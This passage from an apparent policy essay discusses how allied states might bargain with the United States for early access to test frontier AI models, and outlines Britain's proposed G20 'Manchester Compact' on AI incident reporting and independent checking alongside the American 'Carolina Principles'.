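The main problem is that the United States would have to want partners, and in 2026 its government has mostly wanted its own agencies to go first. Membership wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. The F-35 programme has three tiers of partner, and a country's tier affects how much technology it receives and when. A junior member of a similar AI programme might pay a large contribution and still have to wait its turn. A written place in the queue would at least be better than what UK AISI had in September, when it was moved to the back because of a request it couldn't read.

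If Washington refused, Belfield writes, allies could threaten to build a rival project using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Withholding these from an American project would slow it and might persuade the Americans to let the allies join. He doubts the threat would be fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China.

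In a milder form of joint bargaining, several states would ask only for testing access. They could offer developers one skilled team, one secure facility and one set of terms instead of a dozen separate requests. In the previous section's formula, this would raise the value of the findings and the sales at stake while lowering the cost and the leak risk. It would suit countries too small to support a strong institute alone.

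Keeping the group together is difficult because a developer or the White House can offer one member a better, separate deal, and the members with the most to offer have the best alternatives. Britain's behaviour in 2026 is an example. In September, Finland and Norway launched a declaration on human control of frontier AI at the UN General Assembly, with a proposal for global oversight. Twenty-two countries joined it, including Australia, but not Britain or the United States, according to Mitk.am, an Armenian news site. It quotes a person familiar with British thinking who said the government feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. Three weeks later, the White House dropped its objection to early access for UK AISI, and no one announced anything similar for the countries that had signed.

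Ministers had also lobbied hard, so staying out of the declaration may not be what won Britain its access. But Britain, the state with the best institute, has the strongest reason not to upset Washington, and a bargaining group without Britain would have much less testing skill to offer.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham plans to seek an agreement that the United States could sign. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. He wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

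The compact would have four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles match what a national institute wants, but they are still very general. Downing Street hasn't specified who would receive the incident reports, how soon, or whether a near miss would count. It also hasn't said whether an "independent expert" could be a foreign government's institute, or whether the expert would see a model before its release. Whether the compact would help Kenya or Australia at all depends on these details. California's law also requires quick reports, but they go to the state's own authorities.

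UK AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December, and these may fill in some of the detail. But Enikos reports that the Florida summit will have no separate session on AI. The leaders' negotiators usually meet over the following winter, up to March, to settle what the next summit will try to agree. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late.

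The main objection is that the United States may accept only a compact too weak to matter. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, Stan (2026) reported at the start of September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. That month, all members, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The non-binding principles call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid new regulators.

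The two texts may be easier to combine than they look. The Carolina Principles also urge governments and companies to work more closely in vetting new technologies, and a compact that assigned independent checks to existing institutes, such as UK AISI and CAISI, would need no new body. Some British officials are considering a two-stage approach, according to Enikos. They would start with technical standards that companies could largely supervise themselves and seek a formal global agreement later. The first stage might get American support, but it would do little for independent checking if companies supervise themselves. The United States, China or both would probably resist the second.

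One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the country would need something like a "coalition of the willing". Members of such a group could agree to share what they already control. They could forward incident reports to each other's institutes within a fixed number of days, recognise each other's security clearances for testing, and avoid signing contracts with developers that forbid sharing conclusions with the group. If Australia had belonged to such a group, other members' institutes could have heard about the Medicare breach soon after Canberra did, before the prime minister announced it. The group still couldn't compel OpenAI to hand over a model or stop an American export order.
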